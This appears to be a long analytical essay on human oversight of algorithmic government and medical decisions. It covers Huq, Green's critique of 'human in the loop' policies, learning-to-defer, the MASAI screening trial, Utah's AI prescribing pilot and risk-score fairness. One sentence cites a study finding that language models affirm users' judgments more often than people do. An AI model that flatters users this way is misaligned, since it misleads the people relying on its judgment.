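Huq considers these and other grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects them all as a general justification. EU law already grants such a right in a limited form. He focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data about, such as those on bail and welfare. On reasons, he notes that officials often act without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a model's designers had reasons for building it as they did. On dignity, he suggests that a welfare claimant may prefer an impersonal machine to a powerful stranger who goes through her failings and may dislike her.

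Huq's most important argument is about errors. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after failing an automated background check. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq argues that people with bad cases will appeal too, and he doubts that reviewers can reliably tell these "Elizabeth Taylors" from the Catherines. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a shorter version of his argument, gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved.

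Suppose, for example, that the benefits office stops payment on all 40 claims above the stricter threshold, 15 of them wrongly. A reviewer then accepts two-thirds of the appeals from people who should have kept their benefit and one-fifth of the appeals from people who should have lost it.

| | Mostly Catherines appeal | Mostly Elizabeths appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from the 15 wrongly stopped | 12 | 3 |
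| Benefits rightly restored | 8 | 2 |
| Appeals from the 25 rightly stopped | 5 | 20 |
| Benefits wrongly restored | 1 | 4 |
| Change in total errors | 7 fewer | 2 more |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but different people appeal. Huq expects who appeals to depend more on money, education and social class than on who is right. Even so, the second column does not prove that the office should abolish appeals. If wrongly stopping a benefit is more than twice as bad as wrongly paying one, the good of rightly restoring two benefits outweighs the harm of wrongly restoring four.

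Huq also cites the American federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. The Supreme Court made them optional in 2005, and differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. He concedes that larger differences alone do not prove sentencing got worse, but some studies also found larger racial disparities.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The machine must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet normal industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. Regular audits would check this. If the office's data have no field for a neighbour's money, Huq would have the office add one, which would also help people in Anna's position who would never have appealed. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sympathetically describes this as a right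 to better decisions from humans or machines, and suggests that the public's preference for humans may fade.

### The best reply

Adding a field is a good idea, but the office first has to learn that it is missing, and people like Anna are an obvious source. Huq himself acknowledges that individual reviews can help reveal faults in a system. The new field also won't help Anna pay this month's rent, and next year's claimant will have a circumstance that nobody thought to include.

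The better reply starts from Huq's concession that machines are unsuited, now and for the foreseeable future, to decisions with an ethical element. He also says that many questions in court have one. Whether €300 that merely passes through Anna's account should count against her is partly an ethical question, because the answer depends on what the benefit is for. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated systems often rely too heavily on facts that can be put into numbers, and that this changes the decision itself. An office that once asked whether Anna was entitled to help now asks whether claims like hers usually contain an overpayment. A machine may well make that prediction better than a caseworker, but the prediction looks like the whole decision only because the office dropped the rest when it automated. If this is common, Huq's exception for ethical decisions covers much more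 of the welfare system than he suggests.

Huq also admits that he has no complete answer to the claim that a state's authority over its citizens depends on their taking part in decisions about them. He doesn't find the claim compelling, but counting errors will not change the minds of people who do.

Even if this reply succeeds, it does not show that a person must make every decision. Anna's case supports a hearing before the office takes something away, with someone who can ask what the money was for and overrule the score. It gives no reason to have a caseworker approve claims that the machine would pay anyway. Those who want such hearings should also accept that they may lead to more mistakes overall. In the second column of the table, the office makes two more mistakes in total so that two people in Anna's position can get their benefits back.

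## The view that a human sign-off gives false assurance

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the right to override it. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, reports that the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The job centres could still truthfully say that a human supervised the system.

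Sceptics of human sign-off think cases like this are common. Most do not want machines to decide alone, but they object that laws and agencies treat a person's presence as a safeguard without checking whether it works, and then use it to defend tools that nobody should be using. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the fullest case for this view, based on 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world.

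### What the policies ask for

Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them passed or proposed laws, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Twelve of these laws also let people ask for a human review of an automated decision.

Another 14 documents stress human discretion. Ten concern American risk tools, including one that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which families to investigate. The county emphasises that supervisors have "full discretion". The remaining seven documents say that human involvement must be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

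Green thinks all three approaches fail. A ban on solely automated decisions does not cover most controversial systems, because a person already signs off on them, and an office can avoid the ban by hiring someone to approve everything. A right to later review helps only people who know about it and are able to wait.

He argues that discretion fails because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept poor advice and override good advice. He mentions an exception in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He thinks asking for "meaningful" review adds little, because most reviewers in high-stakes settings are already free to disagree, explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

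Green also borrows a general argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An office adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The argument is convincing when the reviewer has only the algorithm's data, but less so when she also knows something outside it, such as whose money passes through Anna's account. Meehl would still want someone to count how often such knowledge improves the result.

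### How sign-off protects bad tools

Green's second complaint is that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless. He says that if the court doubted that COMPAS was accurate or fair, it should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

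In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A tool that inaccurate might occasionally provide a lead, but the chief and the companies that supplied it bear much of the responsibility for how officers used it.

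Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare claims of human oversight to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They particularly dislike the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, sensors inform a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can be part of that loop. A decision about someone's benefit has no such loop. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping her informed. The phrase therefore suggests control where there may be none. They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it.

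Green's examples show that officials cite human discretion when they defend algorithms, but not that they would have abandoned the algorithms without it. *Loomis* is his best evidence, because the court in that case made discretion a condition of using the score.

### What the reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for adding a person to an automated process without saying what that person should do, and they identify nine roles the person could fill. They take no side on whether people or machines should decide.

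Suppose a rule says that a caseworker must sign before the office stops Anna's benefit. The caseworker may be there to correct errors, including bias and failures to allow for unusual circumstances, or to act as a backup if the system breaks down. She may be there to explain the decision, take responsibility for it, or slow the process down. Her involvement may also be meant as a sign of respect for Anna. Less admirably, the office may want to show that it has done something about the risks, or the caseworkers' union may want to save jobs. The caseworker may also simply be the link between Anna and the software, entering data and passing on the result.

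A caseworker needs different powers for different jobs. She must be able to change the result to correct errors, but she only has to understand a decision to explain it, and only has to be present to take the blame for it. If a rule requires "human review" without saying what the review is for, the office can't tell which powers to grant, and nobody can later tell whether the review worked. If a caseworker hired to catch errors never overrides the model, something may be wrong, but that record doesn't count against one hired to explain its decisions. Wilson and colleagues' question about effects therefore has to cover effects on Anna, such as whether she understands what happened, as well as changes to the result.

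Crootof and colleagues also warn that professionals may say they are needed to catch errors when they mainly want to keep their jobs. They cite the American Medical Association's preference for the term "augmented intelligence" as an example of doctors protecting their role. If errors are the concern, improving the algorithm might be a better remedy. They want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine together, as American rules on railways and nuclear reactors already do.

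### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Even a reviewer with a clear job may be unable to do it. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make about human oversight. Two are about the technology. Organisations assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person if it meets unexpected ones. Seven are about people and machines working together. Organisations assume that the machine does not influence the reviewer's judgment, that a supervised system is not really automated, and that the reviewer has the authority and the practical means to override it. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that a reviewer can make up for a bad system. The last three are that the reviewer knows what to do, is able to do it and has the right intentions.

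Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why intentions matter. Between 2016 and 2019 it compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records, and it often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. But managers set targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper review. Giving staff more authority or better explanations would probably have achieved little while the targets stayed in place.

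*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements like this "fictional human oversight". It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence and authority, and whether their organisation protects them when they disagree.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) thinks such checks should also look at the people around the reviewer. She argues that professionals develop their expertise by dealing with colleagues, software developers and the people they make decisions about. A caseworker unsure about Anna's deposits might once have asked a colleague, but a precise-looking score can make the question seem unnecessary. If the caseworker also talks to the developers, they may learn that their data have no field for a neighbour's money.

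Banks offers little direct evidence that scores reduce conversation between colleagues. She cites a study in which language models affirmed users' judgments 49 percent more often than people did, but a risk score contains no flattery. Still, if she is right about expertise, a test of caseworkers working alone will not show how well they review decisions in a real office.

### Justify, test and ask the public

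Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for important decisions before they do so, starting with a written explanation of why they should use one at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. Whether he would allow other uses depends on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how far the agency can trust the algorithm. To be trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests on the task in question and be open to inspection. The tests should be stricter when mistakes do more harm.

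| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, mostly or entirely | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, mostly or entirely |

Where the table says that people decide "mostly or entirely", they may use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps. Green thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse when an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

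The next step is to test any proposed combination of people and algorithm. Developers would begin with members of the public in a laboratory, which is fairly quick, and then repeat the experiment with professionals. Anna's office might give caseworkers old files with known outcomes, show the model's score to only half of the caseworkers, and compare the two groups' mistakes. It could start using the model only if the score improved caseworkers' decisions and they could catch the model's errors. After that, it would have to keep monitoring them, for example by checking whether they override the model more often for one racial group.

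Finally, the agency would publish its justification and wait for the public or an elected body to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required something similar for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must submit a report on how they plan to use it, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting.

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, supports testing but notes that while people can easily agree that a medical system should avoid deaths, they disagree about what makes a decision fair. Anna's office has the same problem, because it cannot mark a caseworker's answer right or wrong until somebody decides whether the neighbour's money counts as income.

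Laux adds that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies take this approach to officials by limiting terms of office, dividing power and letting courts overturn decisions, which gives citizens better reasons to trust the government. He would likewise require overseers to justify their methods, publish their results and answer to courts. Groups would make some decisions, and no single body would hold too much power. He would also rotate outside auditors so that they depend less on pleasing the companies they inspect, although a new auditor may know less about the system.

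Laux distinguishes overseers who help make a decision, such as a caseworker who must sign it, from those who can only correct it later, such as an auditor. Baum and Laux (2026) develop this distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* because they find the usual terms for human involvement "vexingly ambiguous".

### Slow committees and weak reviewers

Tests and public meetings take time, and the old way of deciding continues in the meantime. If New York's courts could jail far fewer people without more failures to appear, as Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation suggested, a year's delay for hearings would keep many people in jail unnecessarily. Green would require his full procedure only for high-stakes uses, and he points out that an agency can make other reforms while it waits. But he has no general answer for when the algorithm is the best reform available.

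A committee that approves a system also never meets Anna. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who review only overall performance notice harm to individuals late, while people who must approve every case start to rubber-stamp when there are too many cases. It recommends combining the two, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable people. Green's proposal allows for this, since deciding what counts as Anna's income calls for discretion, and under his table a person would mostly or entirely make such a decision.

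Institutional oversight can give the same false assurance as an individual's sign-off. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Green's proposed public review would avoid this problem only if the reviewing body could refuse permission to use an algorithm.

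The evidence that is hardest for sceptics to explain comes from Michigan, where a system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93 percent of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not account for the whole gap. Still, it may spare many innocent people even if it lets many false accusations through.

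Sceptics can answer that this is the wrong comparison. Suppose Anna's office would wrongly stop 15 people's benefits if it relied on the model alone, and a hurried reviewer prevents five of those errors. That improves on the model alone, but if the office adopted the model only because she would check it, ten people who would otherwise have kept their benefits have wrongly lost them. The office has to weigh that against the 25 overpayments it caught. The sceptics' answer works only where the promise of review persuades an agency to adopt a tool. Michigan ran MiDAS without reviewers, so even weak review would probably have helped there.

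## The view that authority should be divided by type of case

Green would assign whole tasks to people or to algorithms, but the cases within a single task can also be divided between them. A benefits office could let its model decide the claims it handles well and send the rest to caseworkers, so that each claim goes to whichever is likely to do less harm. Baseball already divides decisions in a similar way, with umpires calling the pitches and a machine ruling only on calls that a player challenges.

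### A rule for referring cases

The expected loss from a decision is the chance of a mistake multiplied by how bad the mistake would be. The office should send a claim to a person when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

The cost of review includes the caseworker's time and the claimant's wait, measured on the same scale as the mistakes.

Suppose the office has 800 clear claims and 200 hard ones, and all mistakes are equally bad. The machine errs in 2 percent of the clear claims and 30 percent of the hard ones. Caseworkers err in 10 percent of the clear claims and 20 percent of the hard ones.

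| | Errors in clear claims | Errors in hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| People decide everything | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Machine decides clear claims, people decide hard ones | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| The same, but people see the machine's answer first | 16 | 56 | 72 |

Dividing the claims between the machine and the caseworkers works better than giving them all to either one, even though the caseworkers are much less accurate overall. Someone who compared only their average accuracy, as in the studies Meehl collected, would have given every claim to the machine.

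The last row covers the case where seeing the machine's answer raises the caseworkers' error rate on hard claims to 28 percent, because they sometimes accept a wrong answer they would not have reached themselves. The office still pays for 200 reviews, but they prevent four mistakes instead of 20. By the rule above, reviewing a hard claim is then worthwhile only if a review costs less than a fiftieth as much as a mistake, rather than a tenth.

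Hiding the machine's answer would avoid this, but the caseworker would lose any useful information in it. Even if she sees the answer, she may not get much out of it. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The model used one clue, a flickering face, far better than the participants did, and showing them its prediction only partly closed the gap. Guo and colleagues also note that in many studies people working with AI did worse than the AI alone.

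### Finding the cases that people decide better

The simplest way to sort claims is by the model's confidence. If the model estimates a 97 percent or a 3 percent chance that a claim contains an overpayment, the model decides, and if the chance is near 50 percent, a caseworker decides. But this method covers only half of the rule, because it ignores whether the caseworker can do better. She would also be guessing on some claims, and sending her those achieves nothing.

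Computer scientists have developed methods called "learning to defer" for deciding which cases a system should refer to a person. Developers collect old cases for which they know both the true outcome and what a person decided. They use these to estimate how likely the machine and the person each are to get a new case wrong, and the system refers the case if the person's advantage is large enough. Developers can also train the predictions and the referrals together. Training then doesn't penalise the model for errors on cases it will hand over, so it can specialise in the ones it keeps.

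Referring cases to experts makes the most sense if they know something that isn't in the data. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. If two patients have identical records, an algorithm that uses only those records must treat them alike. A doctor who can tell which of the two is in danger must be using something else, such as how ill the patient looks.

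They tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency rooms with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whom to admit, but the decision could also have been based on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a points table that uses nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86 percent of the patients. Only about 42 percent turned out to be in danger, meaning that they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back. The doctors admitted 99 percent of the patients in danger. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98 percent of them while admitting fewer patients overall.

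When the researchers grouped 2,893 patients by identical records, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They therefore used a looser standard and put patients together if no algorithm of a chosen type could usefully tell them apart. They chose decision trees with at most three questions in a row, which produced seven groups. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still helped predict who was in danger.

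Suppose, for example, that 100 patients look alike to the algorithm and 40 of them are in danger. The algorithm can only give each of them a risk of 40 percent. A doctor admits 60, of whom 34 are in danger, and sends home 40, of whom 6 are. Anyone who knows her decisions can now put the risk at 57 percent for the patients she admitted and 15 percent for the others. Alur and colleagues prove that, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping, using an expert's decisions like this reduces the average squared error by at least

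4 × *C*²

Here *C* is the covariance between her decisions and the outcomes. It equals the share of patients who were both admitted and in danger, 0.34, minus the share we would expect if her decisions were unrelated to danger, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. So *C* is 0.10, and the error falls by at least 0.04, from 0.24 to about 0.20.

The real gain was much smaller. Using the doctors' decisions reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors seemed to know something the simple trees missed, but a more complex algorithm might have found some of it in the same nine facts.

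Even so, a hospital can use the groups to divide the work in many ways. For each of the seven groups, it can admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decisions to the doctors, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One cautious policy automatically admits everyone in the riskiest group, 7.6 percent of patients, and leaves the rest to the doctors. Its results are the same as the doctors' own, because they already admitted everyone in that group.

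A policy that automates more, 86 percent of decisions, leaves only one group of patients to the doctors. It admits 53.6 percent of patients who are not in danger, compared with the doctors' 77 percent, but it catches 97.4 percent of patients who are in danger, compared with the doctors' 99.7 percent. If 42 percent of patients are in danger, then for every 1,000 patients the policy avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions and misses about 10 more patients in danger. It is better than leaving every decision to the doctors only if missing a patient in danger is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The policy does not meet medical guidelines, under which an algorithm should catch at least 99 percent of patients in danger.

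### What the division does to effort

The caseworkers' error rate depends on how hard they work, as well as on the claim and on whether they see the machine's answer. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study this by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate, with a machine as the superior and a caseworker as the subordinate.

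The machine finds the office's favourite option, worth *B*, with probability *E*. The caseworker finds her own favourite with probability *e*, and it is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to the office. Whoever has authority uses their own answer if they have one and otherwise accepts the other's. The office can therefore expect

machine has authority: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

caseworker has authority: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

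The caseworker chooses how much effort to make, and more effort raises *e*. If the machine has authority, her work matters only when the machine finds nothing, so she is tempted to make little effort. If she has authority, she works harder, but not as hard as she would without a machine to fall back on.

In the invented example below, *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.9. The caseworker values the machine's choice half as much as her own, and her effort follows the simplest version of the model.

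| | Chance that the caseworker finds an answer | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100% | 90 |
| Machine succeeds 60% of the time, caseworker has authority | 70% | 81 |
| Machine succeeds 60% of the time, machine has authority | 40% | 74 |
| Machine succeeds 95% of the time, caseworker has authority | 53% | 92 |
| Machine succeeds 95% of the time, machine has authority | 5% | 95 |

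The office does worse with the mediocre machine than with no machine, whoever has authority, because the caseworker's lost effort outweighs the machine's help. The very good machine should have authority, even though the caseworker then does almost nothing.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable machine than it could have. It may even prefer a biased one whose choices staff dislike so much that they work hard to avoid them. A benefits office that did this would risk bad decisions about claimants to keep its caseworkers attentive, which would be hard to defend in public. The results are also purely theoretical, and they depend on how strongly the machine affects staff effort.

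The order of events also matters. In the model, the caseworker works on a claim before she knows whether the machine has found an answer. If the machine instead went first and passed on only the claims it could not settle, she would know that every claim she received depended on her, and with the numbers above she would always find an answer. Even the mediocre machine would then give the office 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 96, more than any arrangement in the table. This is a good argument for dividing claims before people start work on them, provided that the machine can detect when it has failed, as it always can in the model.

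### Breast screening in Sweden

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read them, and the software also marked suspicious areas. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the usual one.

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the earlier results, in which AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent while screening found 29 percent more cancers. Screening usually takes two readings per woman, so a 44 percent cut leaves about 1.1, which means nearly nine women in ten probably had only one reader.

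These results did not settle whether single readers were missing dangerous cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) examined this in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by counting interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This result met the trial's aim of showing that screening with AI was not appreciably worse.

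ecancer describes this difference as a 12 percent reduction. But it amounts to roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The extra cancers found at screening did not come at the price of more false alarms. According to epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups.

MASAI is strong evidence for using a score to decide where radiologists should spend their time. It is much weaker evidence for letting a machine clear women without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist looked at every image. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the images and how much came from the marks, since the AI group had both.

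### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah, which the company Nolla Health announced in October 2026, goes further and lets AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's prior approval. Adults with acne answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with an app, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the list contains only treatments applied to the skin and that the system does not handle severe acne. The pilot divides authority by starting with a type of case chosen because mistakes should do little harm.

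Within that type, oversight loosens as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, mentions three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of them:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
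- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the schedule differently, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both descriptions, doctors have final authority only in the first stage.

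The AI can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95 percent of its prescriptions, the prescriptions cause no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The first two conditions are easier to meet than they sound. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of seeing no such harm in 500 patients. Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations, so the system could meet the agreement target without improving. Doctors reviewing prescriptions that are already written may also accept some they would not have chosen themselves.

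The pilot has other safeguards. Patients can message a doctor at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants permission for 12 months and bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

### Confident mistakes

Sorting by confidence fails when a model is confidently wrong. For example, Anna's score may be far above the threshold because of her neighbour's money, so a system that refers only borderline claims would treat hers as clear.

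A few such claims can cancel the benefit of dividing the work. Suppose the machine is confident about 30 of the 200 hard claims in the first example, and wrong about all 30. It decides those itself and sends the other 170 to caseworkers, who get 20 percent of them wrong. The total is 16 + 30 + 34 = 80 errors, four more than if the machine had decided everything. The machine would have made 30 errors on the claims it passed on, compared with the caseworkers' 34.

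An office can look for the model's confident mistakes by sending caseworkers a random sample of the claims that seem clear. But if it samples 80 of the 800 clear claims, it should expect to find only one or two machine errors, while the caseworkers will make about eight, so most disagreements will be the caseworkers' fault. The office has to investigate each disagreement, because counting them all as machine errors would make an accurate model appear unreliable.

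### Who sets the losses

The first example treated all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that the machine's 60 errors on hard claims are all missed overpayments, while the caseworkers' 40 are all benefits wrongly stopped. If we ignore the cost of review, caseworkers should get the hard claims only if wrongly stopping a benefit is less than 1.5 times as bad as missing an overpayment. Anyone who thinks it is twice as bad should leave those claims to the machine. Alur and colleagues deliberately leave this weighting to the people who run the system, and acknowledge that fairness and other aims may be hard to express as a loss.

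In Utah, people disagreed about who should judge the risks. The state had allowed another company, Doctronic, to use AI to renew prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it and recommended suspending the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Nolla, by contrast, worked with the medical board before launching its acne pilot. Doctors are well qualified to estimate how often a treatment will cause harm, but their training does not determine how much harm is acceptable in return for cheaper and faster care.

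Weighing errors does not help with claims like Anna's, where people disagree about the right answer. Supporters of dividing authority would have a person decide these claims, however confident the model is. But somebody has to recognise such claims first, and the model's data show only a deposit of €300 a month. Unless the office asks Anna about the money before it stops her benefit, it will probably keep treating her claim as a clear case.

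## Do scoring systems remove ambiguity?

A formula has no noise, so Anna's file gets the same score every time the benefits office runs it. But whether the neighbour's €300 should count as income is just as debatable as before. The model treats all regular deposits alike, but not because anyone decided it should.

Before developers can score anyone, they have to settle other open questions, including what to predict, which kind of fairness to aim for, and which of many equally accurate models to use.

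### Choosing what to predict

American hospitals use commercial software to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

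Testing how well the software predicted costs could not have revealed the problem, because cost was the wrong target. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, but the manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to that hospital.

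The new target is better, but it is still a choice. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients might count chronic conditions, while one that wants to do the most good might look for patients whose health would improve most with extra care. Someone has to decide what "need" means before data can be used to show that cost is a poor measure of it.

Courts and prisons have the same difficulty defining reoffending. Developers often define it as a new arrest. RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, instead predicts whether a released prisoner will receive a new prison sentence within five years and begin to serve it. Someone who is arrested but not convicted is a reoffender only under the first definition.

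Even the stricter definition is hard to apply. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which does not count as recidivism. They wrote a program to apply the legal rules to old cases. Specialists at the Catalan justice department checked samples of its output and explained the mistakes. The researchers then revised the program until it matched the specialists' labels completely. The program now applies the definition consistently, but lawmakers and officials had to supply it.

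### Fair in which sense?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that equally reliable ratings made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

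Her argument uses four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) right flags. For each right flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

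FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Missed | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
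| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The tool's owner could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 160 more people in group B. That would be absurd, and flags would be correct 60 percent of the time in group A but only 39 percent of the time in group B. Raising the threshold for group A would be more sensible, but the tool would miss more of that group's reoffenders. All the rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

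In Chouldechova's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. Because arrest records are racially biased, part of this gap may come from using arrests to measure reoffending. A different measure could change the fairness figures too.

The same arithmetic applies to human judges. If a judge sorts defendants into high and low risk by instinct, and the high-risk judgments are equally reliable for both groups, the error rates will also be unequal when the base rates differ. The score made this conflict between equal reliability and equal error rates much easier to measure, but did not create it.

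Someone still has to choose between the two kinds of fairness. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares more about his chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and her equation doesn't show which kind to prefer.

### Equally good models, different answers

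Risk tools are only moderately accurate. Researchers often measure their accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A review of nine sentencing tools found AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82, or from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

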